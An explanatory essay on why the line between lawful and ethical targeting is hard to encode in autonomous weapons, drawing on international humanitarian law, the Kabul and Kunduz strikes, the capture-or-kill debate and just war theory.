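# Why the boundary between lawful and ethical targeting is hard to write into code for autonomous weapons

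## The rules of targeting and what a program would have to decide

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces already use several kinds. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to these weapons as it does to rifles and bombs. But the law permits some attacks that most people would think wrong, such as shooting a small child who is scouting for the enemy. A soldier who sees the child can decline to fire, but with an autonomous weapon, someone has to decide beforehand when it should hold its fire and express that decision in a form a computer can execute.

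### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Many warships carry a fast-firing gun as a last defence against missiles. Its radar tracks objects near the ship. Once the crew switches on the automatic mode, the system fires at anything whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile, because a missile may leave people only seconds to react. An operator watches and can stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL worldwide, counts these close-in weapon systems as autonomous weapons, along with mines and certain "loitering" munitions, which circle an area until they find something to strike. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person activates the weapon, and sensor readings such as heat, shape or speed then trigger a strike when they match a general pattern called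 the target profile. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, since the sensor can be as basic as the pressure plate in a landmine.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this broad definition as the standard view, shared by the US Department of Defense and many critics of the weapons, but object that it includes missile interceptors and mines that have existed for decades. The American definition expressly includes supervised systems that an operator can override. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a negotiating draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), also includes systems whose target parameters are set by a human operator. On 4 September 2026 the convention's 128 states agreed on the basic elements of a definition, as Italy's disarmament delegation (2026)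 reported. The broad definition is the useful one for the problem of writing ethics into code, because the difficulty arises whenever the last human choice comes before the strike rather than at the moment of the strike.

### The four rules

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States and some other military powers never ratified it, but its core targeting rules bind them as customary law.

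Under the rule of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52), attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Combatants are members of the armed forces other than medical personnel and chaplains. Civilians lose their protection "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, and regain it when they stop. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A tank meets that test by its nature, while a school can meet it only while soldiers are using it or about to. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian and that the enemy is not using a house or school for military action.

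The law also protects combatants once they are hors de combat ("out of the fight"). Article 41 covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to fight back, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It also covers people whom the attacker should have recognised as hors de combat, so failing to notice a surrender is not automatically an excuse. Article 40 prohibits conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors.

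Most attacks on military objectives near towns put civilians at risk, and IHL does not forbid all of the resulting deaths. Incidental harm is civilian death, injury or damage caused by an attack aimed at something else. Under the rule of proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)), an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the number of civilians an attack actually kills does not settle whether it was lawful.

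Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that limit incidental harm. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and must cancel or suspend the attack once it is clear that the target is unlawful or that the incidental harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations.

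### Prohibitions, duties and permissions

The law can prohibit an act, require it, or permit it. Here, "permit" means to allow without requiring. Logicians write O(a) for "a is obligatory". An act a is then prohibited when O(not-a) holds, and permitted when neither O(a) nor O(not-a) holds.

Most of the law of targeting takes the form of prohibitions. Civilians "shall not be the object of attack"; neither shall a soldier who has surrendered. No targeting rule in the Protocol requires anyone to attack, and Article 43 gives combatants a right to participate in hostilities, not an obligation. The prohibitions therefore leave many attacks that a soldier may either carry out or forgo. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) sort the law on autonomous weapons by what it permits, prohibits and requires. The main permission they identify is that people may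 rely partly on autonomous functions in targeting, which states seem to agree on because nothing in treaty or custom prevents it.

The duties in Article 57 cover parts of that field. A commander who can stop a supply column equally well at either of two bridges must bomb the one farther from the village. But on the usual reading, once an attack on an enemy soldier satisfies the rules, the commander has no legal duty to ask whether killing that soldier today is worthwhile. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) calls IHL a "minimum, foundational legal threshold", and a minimum leaves commanders much to decide for themselves.

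Armies settle some of what the law leaves open through rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when its members may or must use force. These are often stricter than the law. A commander might forbid firing on any vehicle that nobody has identified by eye, even where a radar track would be legally sufficient. An order such as "hold the crossing" can also create a duty within that army to use force that the law only permits, but it cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Soldiers must use their own judgement on whatever the orders leave open. Bruun and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of autonomous weapons may be off-limits for reasons of policy or ethics rather than law, and the ICRC holds that states must address the ethical concerns as well as meet the legal requirements.

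### Lawful, acceptable and detectable

We can define three sets of attacks: those that are lawful, those that are ethically acceptable, and those that a program can single out from its inputs because nothing else in its surroundings would produce the same readings. Three invented cases show that no two of these sets are identical.

Suppose an armistice takes effect at noon and both armies know it. At ten to twelve, a sniper has an enemy army cook in view, peeling potatoes a kilometre behind the front. Shooting the cook would be lawful, because the cook belongs to the armed forces and is neither wounded nor surrendering, and no civilians are nearby, but hardly anyone would defend it as ethical.

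Two vans of the same model might drive the same road after dark, one carrying mortar shells to an enemy battery and the other carrying flour to a bakery. An attack on the shells is lawful and an attack on the flour is not, but a drone's heat camera returns the same picture of both. A program with only that picture must treat the vans alike. The ICRC raises similar cases, such as a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief means to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation in hostilities, and an attacker may lawfully shoot the thief for as long as it lasts. A thief who wants to sell the weapons for private gain could make the same movements, but that theft is not direct participation and the thief keeps civilian protection.

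Suppose two enemy sentries carry the same rifle and have the same heat signature. One guards shells that will hit a town tomorrow, and the other guards a depot that his own army emptied last week without telling him. The law treats both men alike because they are combatants. The platoon facing them has learned from a prisoner that the depot is empty and sees no reason to kill the man guarding it, but an infrared sight cannot detect this difference between the two sentries.

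Killing the cook or the second sentry would serve no purpose, but the two cases pose different problems for a designer. A program can read a clock, so anyone who thought of the armistice could write code to stop the firing early. The designer would have to foresee the case, and people would have to agree that the exception is right. In the sentry's case, a program can't tell from an infrared image alone that it should spare him. Someone would have to give it the prisoner's information, perhaps as a set of coordinates to avoid. What a program can single out therefore depends on its equipment and data. Better sensors can bring its selection closer to the set of lawful targets or the set of acceptable ones, but they don't make those two sets more alike.

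A designer can always be more cautious by narrowing the conditions for firing, even to the point where the weapon never fires. But the weapon then won't make some lawful and acceptable attacks, including some that would have protected people. The ship's gun mostly avoids this tradeoff. A missile closing on a warship is a military objective by nature, has nobody aboard, and moves like few other things at sea, so in this one case the three sets nearly coincide.

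### The steps of a coded decision

Away from the open sea, a designer has to break the decision into steps. "Decision" here means only the program's output; the ICRC holds that the decision to attack always belongs to a human being. For example, a drone might patrol ten kilometres of road for two hours to destroy enemy armoured vehicles. Its specification, a statement of wanted behaviour precise enough for engineers to build and test the machine, would have to cover six steps.

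1. Sense. The drone turns its surroundings into numbers such as pixel values, temperatures and speeds. Specifying this step means fixing which quantities the drone measures, how finely, and in what weather and light. Whatever these numbers leave out is missing from every later step, and no sensor measures allegiance or intent.

2. Classify. The program attaches a label to the numbers, for instance "enemy armoured vehicle" or "other". The designer has to define the labels and decide how sure the program must be before it applies one. If the bar is 95 per cent and the program's confidence scores are accurate, then among the cases that just clear the bar one in twenty is something else. The Protocol's presumption in favour of civilians comes without a percentage, so the designer has to supply one.

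3. Estimate harm. The program predicts what the strike would do to people and things nearby. That takes a model of the warhead, some assumption about how many people are inside buildings the camera cannot see into, and a decision about which consequences count. The law includes indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, such as the effects of a power cut on a hospital.

4. Test legality. Label and estimate go in, and "forbidden" or "not forbidden" comes out. This is the legal filter. To specify it, someone must restate the four rules as conditions on the numbers available, including the word "excessive". States agree that IHL applies to these weapons but differ over how, and Persi Paoli and colleagues trace many of the differences to old disputes of interpretation that autonomous weapons amplify. A diplomatic text can leave such a dispute open. A program has to run on one reading of it.

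5. Choose. Several options may survive the filter, and one of them is always to do nothing. Specifying the choice means giving the program an objective, a statement of what it should try to achieve. The law offers little help beyond the duty to prefer the less dangerous of equivalent targets. "Fire whenever the filter allows it" is also an objective, and a designer who never thinks about this step may end up with it by default.

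6. Act. The drone releases its weapon, or else waits, gives a warning or refers the case to an operator. The specification must state how recent the earlier readings have to be and up to what moment the program or a person can still call the strike off.

Real systems need not contain six separate modules, but the questions remain whether or not any line of code corresponds to them. A landmine responds to a single condition, enough weight on a plate. The people who designed and laid it answered the other questions, well or badly, by choosing where to put it and how long to leave it there. A program trained on examples could also blur the steps.

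### Judging the attack before it happens

The rules bind people, so a person has to judge whether the attack is lawful. Someone firing a rifle can make that judgement moments before the shot. The user of an autonomous weapon must make it before activation, and the sensors later determine when and where the weapon strikes. Bruun and colleagues count it as a distinctive feature of such weapons that people make parts of the decision to apply force further in advance and will not necessarily know the exact target, location or timing.

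In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can make the assessments that IHL requires. The user must therefore be satisfied that every strike that could follow is lawful. A rifle shot requires this judgement about one strike, but the drone requires it about every strike that could occur on those ten kilometres within those two hours. Each added kilometre or hour adds cases to check, and the condition fails if even one foreseeable strike would be unlawful. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then goes back to carrying only civilians before the weapon strikes. The user's judgement was correct while the soldiers were aboard, but the strike still hits a civilian object.

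The ICRC notes that not everyone accepts this account of when an attack begins, and Bruun and colleagues found that states differ on how far ahead users can or must meet their obligations. The ICRC is also campaigning for a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest, so a strict reading helps its case. But even if the attack began only when the sensors locked on to something, the weapon would still fire without further human approval, and the person who activated it would still have had to rely on a forecast.

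An operator who watches a drone's video and can stop it in time can still carry out the duty to cancel an attack. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such an operator, and most work only where civilians are absent or kept out. A later edition of the paper, ICRC (2026), reports a trend towards looser limits on where armed forces may use these weapons and what they may target. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its speed does not excuse the user from the duty, and the law may require a slower weapon if one is feasible and would spare civilians.

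The designer works even earlier, often years before anyone activates the weapon and without knowing which war it will be used in. A sniper can decide to spare the cook at the last moment. A machine can spare him only if the reason to do so is already in the code or in the settings the user chose before the patrol, or if an operator is watching and has time to step in.

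## Lawful attacks that look wrong

The cook and the two sentries are fictional, but soldiers, courts and military investigators have dealt with similar real cases, in which someone with a claim to know the law called an attack lawful and many people still thought it wrong. These cases involve a child scouting for the enemy, a soldier taking a bath, a family that an American drone killed by mistake, and a crowd of villagers around two stranded fuel tankers. The attack looks wrong for a different reason in each. The authority for calling it lawful ranges from a veteran's reading of the rules to a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, and some of these claims hold up better than others.

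### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre served in Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon working group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), a talk about his book of the same name, he described a patrol that Drone Wars UK's *Book review* dates to 2004. His sniper team climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border at night to look for Taliban fighters crossing over. At sunrise the soldiers found that they had little cover and that the nearby village knew they were there. A girl of five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around them as she and the soldiers watched each other. The team heard a radio chirp and worked out that she was reporting on them. She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and eventually the team had to leave.

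The soldiers later discussed what they would do if another civilian found them, and nobody raised the idea of shooting the girl. They thought they might detain the next civilian and search for a radio, to know how long they had before the enemy learned their position.

Scharre nevertheless thinks the law would have allowed it. He argues that the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants and that a person's status depends on what that person does, so the girl was a lawful target because she was scouting for the enemy. He thinks shooting her would have been wrong because she didn't know any better and someone had pressed her into it. He offers no evidence of the pressure, but with a child of five it hardly matters whether an adult threatened her or merely asked. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports that Scharre used the story in a later lecture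 to ask how anyone would design a robot to distinguish what is legal from what is right.

### The naked soldier

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer collected older examples in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), drawing on the writings of five soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and didn't want to fire. The Past's *War Classics*, a review of the book, lists some of their reasons, including that one enemy was bathing, another was lighting a cigarette, and another was basking in the spring sunshine. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, saw a German through a telescopic sight, bathing in the enemy's third line of trenches. Graves disliked the thought of killing a naked man, so he passed the rifle to his sergeant, a better shot, who killed the German.

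Walzer does not think a soldier who holds fire in such a case is obeying a rule. Soldiers may be attacked at any time, even in the bath. Additional Protocol I supports him. *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma*, an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, points out that the Protocol's tests of effective contribution and definite advantage apply only to objects. Combatants are military objectives simply because they are combatants. An attacker must therefore assess a bridge's current military value to the enemy before bombing it, but Graves's sergeant only needed to know that the man in the bath was an enemy soldier.

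This killing troubles people because the man was harmless when he died. But he wouldn't have stayed harmless. Unlike the cook, who has only ten minutes of war left, he would have put his uniform back on and perhaps manned a machine gun that evening. That is the main argument for the law making no exception for a bathing soldier.

In Ukraine, small drones have made such scenes common. The Past's reviewer wonders how operators feel when they see a soldier's last moment of terror as the drone chases him down. The soldier may be alone and may have thrown away his rifle, but neither fact protects him. Running doesn't protect him either, because the law allows attacks on retreating troops. He gains protection only once he is hors de combat, for instance because he has surrendered or his wounds have disabled him. An operator therefore breaks the law by sending a second drone to kill a man lying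 helpless from the first explosion.

Graves was about seven hundred yards from the bather. A drone's camera may show its operator a target's face and hands from a few metres away, which makes the killing harder to watch but a surrender easier to recognise. Since Article 41 protects anyone the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, an operator with this close view is less able to claim that he didn't know.

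### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul. The people behind the strike had followed the car for eight hours and believed the driver was preparing to attack the airport for the local branch of Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker for an American charity. The strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that campaigns for civilians in war, published the victims' names and ages, including Hayat, who was two, and Malika, who was three.

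General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, first called the attack a "righteous strike" (Common Dreams, 2021). The Pentagon later admitted a mistake and asked the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, to investigate. He interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 involved in the strike. His report is secret, but the US Air Force's public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), gives his conclusions. Those involved sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat, three days after an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. They were wrong about the car and about who was near it. Said found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already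 believes.

Nobody had meant to kill a civilian, but ten people died because of an honest error. One critic, quoted in Common Dreams, asked how there could have been a mistake if no one had acted wrongly. Legally, attackers must judge an attack before they make it, using the information they can get in time. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target, and reasonably concludes that it is a car bomb, has followed the rules even if the car turns out to be carrying water bottles. Said applied this standard when he told reporters that the conclusion was "not unreasonable" and "just turned out to be incorrect".

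It is less clear whether the strike met the standard. The finding comes from an American officer investigating American forces, and outsiders can't check it against the evidence. Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review found signs of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Said thought a person would have had to be looking for those signs to notice them, but Article 57 requires attackers to look. *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, published in Just Security, objected to treating the errors as honest mistakes of the moment, because a drone strike relies on techniques that the military has refined over many years, unlike a checkpoint gunner's decision to fire on a speeding car. Two senior commanders then reviewed Said's report and made no recommendations about holding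 anyone accountable, according to Hadley (2021) in *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*.

Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, argue that armed forces use the word "mistake" too generously. Using the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, they found that errors were far more common than the military generally acknowledged. They also found that some errors were predictable because the military had learned little from earlier ones. Several international courts, they add, have held that recklessness, meaning knowingly running a serious risk, can count as criminal intent. Their argument keeps the rule on reasonable mistakes but narrows it, because a force that has misread the same kind of evidence many times has less excuse for misreading it again.

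### Kunduz, September 2009

German prosecutors and courts examined an earlier strike in Afghanistan at much greater length, and largely in public. The European Court of Human Rights set out the facts in its judgment, which Rešlová reproduces in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in a river about seven kilometres from a German base, and the fighters got people from nearby villages to draw off the fuel. The base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, knew of intelligence about a plan to attack the base with vehicles full of explosives. He watched the sandbank on aerial video, and his staff arranged at least seven calls to an informant, who kept insisting that only insurgents were there. At 1.49 in the morning, on Klein's orders, two American jets dropped two 500-pound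 bombs.

Nobody has established how many people died. An Afghan commission counted 69 insurgents and 30 civilians among the dead, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians, many of them children. Abdul Hanan, who took the case to the European Court, lost two sons, aged twelve and eight.

To get the jets, Klein declared "troops in contact", although his troops were not in contact with anyone. He refused the pilots' offer to scatter the crowd by flying low over it. But he also rejected the 2,000-pound bombs they suggested, chose delayed fuses to limit the blast, and forbade the pilots to attack people who ran away after the explosions. He believed those people were Taliban fighters and therefore lawful targets, so he was showing more restraint than he thought the law required.

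The German proceedings came out in Klein's favour. In April 2010 the Federal Prosecutor General closed a criminal investigation. Under German law, the crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires direct intent, and Klein had expected no civilian deaths. The intent requirement came before the Federal Constitutional Court in May 2015 (*Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, entry on German practice, 2015), and the court left the prosecutor's decision standing. Relatives of the dead also sued for compensation, but the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claim in 2016 (translated in Wedel, *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck*). It held that the tankers and the fighters were lawful targets, that Klein had made every feasible check, and that he could not be blamed for facts he neither knew nor could have known. In November 2020 the Constitutional Court declined to hear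 the relatives' complaint. *German Constitutional Court affirms that only States can bring claims for compensation* (Dürr and Talmon, 2021) explains that the court relied on the lower court's findings and did not examine the strike for itself. In February 2021 the European Court of Human Rights decided only that Germany had investigated properly.

On those findings, Kunduz is another honest error. But the prosecutor also wrote that even if Klein should have anticipated several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the expected military advantage of destroying the tankers and killing Taliban fighters. He thought an attack was disproportionate only if the civilian harm was obviously excessive. This claim is harsher because it would also apply to a commander who understood from the video that villagers were collecting fuel and bombed them along with the tankers.

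No court has endorsed it. The Federal Court of Justice remarked that civilian deaths are not necessarily disproportionate merely because the military advantage is short-lived, but Dürr and Talmon class the remark as obiter, or not essential to the decision. In 2011 a German parliamentary inquiry came close to the opposite view, concluding that Klein had broken some of the NATO force's rules of engagement and that the strike could not count as proportionate and should not have gone ahead. It still found his decision understandable. The prosecutor and the inquiry don't flatly contradict each other, since the inquiry measured Klein against orders that were stricter than the law. The prosecutor considered any breach of those orders irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful.

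### Was the girl taking a direct part in hostilities?

Scharre wrongly calls the girl an "active combatant", and the error affects whether shooting her would be lawful. A combatant belongs to the armed forces, and an enemy may shoot him in his sleep. The girl was a civilian, so shooting her could be lawful only while she took a direct part in hostilities.

The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which does not bind states, gives the most detailed account of that phrase. It sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a specific military operation that the act is an integral part of. The act's purpose must be to support one side to the detriment of the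 other.

Telling fighters by radio where a sniper team is hiding, so that they can attack it, meets all three conditions. In a similar case, the ICRC considers that an unarmed civilian sitting in a restaurant is probably taking a direct part in hostilities if he uses a phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force.

Neither her age nor coercion makes her immune from attack. The ICRC reads the third condition as being about the act's objective purpose rather than the person's state of mind, and it accepts that children and civilians acting under compulsion can lose their protection. Article 77 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to keep children under fifteen out of hostilities and gives them special protection if the enemy captures them. It contains no exemption from attack for a child who takes part anyway.

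So the law is roughly as Scharre describes it, but the facts are less certain. If the girl was talking to an uncle who wanted to know whether the soldiers were coming down to the village, her report was too remote from any attack to count as direct participation in hostilities. The fighters' arrival suggests otherwise, but they came after she had gone. Scharre also says in the Carnegie talk that the team realised "later" that she had a radio. Until then, the soldiers could see only a small child with goats who kept looking at them, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Any permission to shoot would have begun when they had good reason to think she was passing on their position, and would have ended soon after she finished.

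### Capture or kill

Even if the soldiers had been certain about the radio, they could presumably have captured her, since they were armed men and she was a small child. Lawyers disagree about whether that would have made killing her unlawful.

In section IX of the guidance, the ICRC argued that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. In its example of the man in the restaurant, if his enemies firmly control the area, they may be able to seize him without extra danger to themselves or to bystanders, and then they would not need to kill him. The ICRC conceded that this limit would seldom matter in open battle between armies. The Supreme Court of Israel had adopted a similar rule in 2006 for civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, relying partly on Israeli law.

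The legal scholar Ryan Goodman argued for a broader limit that also protects enemy combatants. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), he wrote that states accepted important restraints on deadly force when they negotiated the modern treaties. His maxim, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Further Debate Over Whether There is a "Least Harmful Means" Rule* (2013), is that forces should capture enemy combatants rather than injure them, injure them rather than kill them, and injure them lightly rather than gravely, whenever the lesser harm is enough to put them out of action. In *What the Critics of the "Lesser Evil" Rule (Still) Get Wrong*, he made the more cautious claim that this duty arises only when killing serves no military need, such as when capture would be equally effective.

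Four American law professors replied that no such duty exists. In *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) argue that soldiers may use lethal force as a first resort against anyone they have identified as an enemy fighter, until that person is hors de combat. In a post on Lawfare, they called Goodman's view "a dangerous misinterpretation" and found no support for it in treaties, customary law, or what states do and believe the law requires of them. The lack of support in state practice and belief is especially important because customary law consists of what states do in the belief that it binds them.

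Part of the dispute concerns Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Goodman reads its drafting history as evidence that killing someone unnecessarily can itself be a forbidden method. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) went back to Henri Meyrowitz, one of the writers Goodman relies on, and found that the passage was about weapons that disable a soldier in battle and then inevitably kill him. On this reading, the article governs the design of a weapon but not the decision to fire it.

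The underlying disagreement is about military necessity. Goodman's critics hold that states already accounted for necessity when they decided that soldiers are lawful targets and prisoners are not, so no further test applies to an individual shot. Goodman and the ICRC hold that necessity still limits force in the particular case. In *Targeted Capture*, Greenawalt (2018) defends the duty to use less restrictive means and contrasts his approach with arguments that take the limit from elsewhere, such as human rights law. The critics have the stronger argument about state practice, and their view is closer to how most armed forces train. Goodman's more cautious version is harder to dismiss because it applies only where the attackers would lose nothing by sparing the enemy.

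The two sides disagree less about people who are effectively captured already. Everyone agrees that a soldier in the enemy's power is protected. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol suggests that troops at the mercy of overwhelming firepower can be in the enemy's power before anyone physically seizes them. Schmitt's reply to Goodman, *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), therefore treats a duty to capture as a separate question from a duty to minimise harm to enemy fighters. A lawyer can deny that soldiers must shoot to wound and still hold that an unarmed man surrounded by a platoon is in effect its prisoner. That reasoning would also protect the girl. It might even protect a lone soldier with an armed drone hovering over him, although few states would accept that, and a drone with no troops nearby usually can't take him prisoner.

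### Humanity and public conscience

The Martens clause is the treaties' most open reference to morality. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, who proposed it when the delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The modern version, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, provides that in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

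Lawyers read this in at least three ways. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties have gaps. Others use it to interpret unclear rules, choosing the more humane meaning. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right and can prohibit something that no treaty or custom forbids. Courts have mostly kept to the first two readings.

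Under the narrow reading, the clause changes none of the four cases. As a guide to interpretation, it gives some support to Goodman and the ICRC, because it is uncertain whether soldiers must capture an enemy when they easily can, and sparing a life is the more humane answer. It could also support a stricter view of how many civilian deaths are "excessive". It gives the bather little protection. The drafters listed the ways a soldier becomes hors de combat, and undressing isn't one of them, so his case isn't really a gap in the treaties.

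Only the boldest reading of the Martens Clause could turn widespread revulsion at a killing into a legal prohibition. Even then, someone would have to establish what the public conscience dictates, and surveys of how people judge such cases give no simple answer. Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually invoke the clause instead to argue that the whole class of weapon is unacceptable. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, Schmitt (2013) criticised Human Rights Watch for blurring the distinction between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. The clause might conceivably support a ban on autonomous weapons without making it unlawful for a soldier with a rifle to shoot a bathing enemy soldier.

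### Which attacks remain lawful

Killing the bather was lawful on nearly every reading. Graves and his sergeant couldn't have captured a man in the third German line, and no one can count on merely wounding a man from seven hundred yards. They could have fired even under Goodman's rule, because the German would soon have been back at his post. The same goes for killing a soldier whom a drone pursues across open ground, provided that he has not surrendered, his wounds have not disabled him and nobody is close enough to take him prisoner. Calling either killing unlawful would mean treating public conscience as law even where the treaties already deal with the case, which the clause's wording discourages. Killing the cook is harder to defend as lawful, since killing him ten minutes before an armistice serves no military need that Goodman would recognise.

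It is also lawful under every interpretation to knowingly cause some civilian deaths, because the rule of proportionality forbids only excessive harm. How much harm counts as excessive is less settled. The prosecutor's view that several dozen deaths at Kunduz would not have been excessive is one official's opinion about a situation that, by his own findings, did not arise.

The legal status of reasonable mistakes is a little less certain. On most readings, an attack is lawful if a soldier took every feasible precaution and still killed a civilian by mistake, and nobody thinks the soldier is a criminal. But Wedel's translation of the Kunduz judgment refers repeatedly to "culpable" violations, which leaves room for the view that the attack itself breaks the rule and the mistake only excuses the soldier. Whether Kabul was such a mistake depends on evidence the United States has not released.

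Of the four cases, the girl's, which Scharre uses to separate law from morality, is the weakest example of a lawful attack. Shooting her would have been lawful if the soldiers knew she was directing fighters towards them, if they fired while she was doing it, and if the critics are right that there is no duty to capture. If any of these conditions fails, the law forbids shooting her, as conscience does. The bather and the foreseen civilian deaths are more reliable examples of the gap between law and conscience.

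| Feature that makes the attack look wrong | Case | Effect on the legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Age or coercion | The girl | None on whether she is a lawful target while she takes a direct part in hostilities. Her age gives her special protection after capture. It may matter indirectly, because a child is easy to capture, if a duty to capture exists. |
| Harmlessness at that moment | The bather; the soldier under a drone | Protects a civilian who is taking no direct part in hostilities. Protects a combatant only if he is captured, surrendering or disabled by wounds or sickness. Lawyers disagree about a combatant whom the attackers could easily capture. |
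| Honest error | Kabul; Kunduz as the German courts saw it | Counts in the attacker's favour if the belief was reasonable and the attacker took all feasible precautions. |
| Knowing harm to civilians | Kunduz as the prosecutor imagined it | Counts against the attack under proportionality, but makes it unlawful only if the expected harm is excessive. Attackers must also take feasible steps to reduce it. |

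## Why the law permits killings that morality may forbid

The legal findings on the bather, Kabul and Kunduz did not depend on which side had good reason to be at war. IHL leaves that question to a separate body of law, centred on the UN Charter, which lets a state use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Philosophers call the rules on going to war *jus ad bellum* and the rules on fighting it *jus in bello*. Because the two are separate, a soldier sent to conquer a neighbouring country and a soldier defending it have the same legal permission to kill. Some philosophers think this is where law and morality differ most, and they disagree about whether the permission should extend to machines.

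### Walzer and the equal right to kill

Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, finds three principles in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*: distinction, proportionality, and the claim that soldiers who follow the first two fight permissibly, whatever their side is fighting for. Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers and says both sides have "an equal right to kill".

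He argues that people lose their right not to be attacked when they become dangerous to others, and soldiers on both sides are dangerous. He adds that ordinary soldiers have little choice about fighting, because the state drafts, deceives and pressures them. He blames their leaders for the crime of starting the war.

Jeff McMahan, the best-known critic of this view, uses one of Walzer's own examples against him. If a bank guard reaches for a gun and a thief shoots him, the thief can't plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer accepts this, and he also accepts that aggression is a crime. McMahan (2004) therefore argues in *The Ethics of Killing in War* that an invading soldier can't plead self-defence either. The defenders threaten him only because he is attacking them, and they have done nothing to lose their right to life.

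Surprise attacks raise another difficulty. Suppose an invader bombs the barracks of an army that has not mobilised and has no plans to fight. The soldiers asleep inside threaten nobody, so on Walzer's criterion they should still be immune. Even if they would fight when attacked, so would many civilians.

McMahan accepts that soldiers are often deceived or coerced, but he thinks this at most excuses their killing and does not make it permissible. Someone with an excuse has still done wrong, though others should not blame him for it. A conscript who believes his government's lies about the enemy may have a good excuse for shooting a defender, but the defender still had a right not to be shot.

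McMahan finds an argument from institutions more persuasive. Courts and armies can't function if their members carry out only the decisions they agree with, so it can be right for an official to enforce a law he considers unjust. But no official may execute a prisoner he knows to be innocent, and McMahan thinks soldiers likewise may not kill people who are defending their country against aggression. In *Laws of War*, he also rejects the idea that soldiers consent to be attacked, as boxers consent to be hit. A young Pole who enlisted to fight the Nazis did not give the Germans permission to kill him by putting on a uniform, which he wore so that they could tell him from a civilian.

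His argument also changes how civilian deaths are weighed. Suppose either army could destroy a certain bridge, and each expects the attack to kill two civilians. Under IHL, both weigh those deaths against the military advantage of destroying the bridge. McMahan objects that military advantage has value only if victory does. Destroying the bridge may help the defenders save their country, which might justify the two deaths. The invaders would be furthering a conquest that ought not to happen, so they have no good to weigh against even one death. He allows an exception where the invaders use force to stop the defenders from committing an atrocity that the invaders could not have prevented by surrendering.

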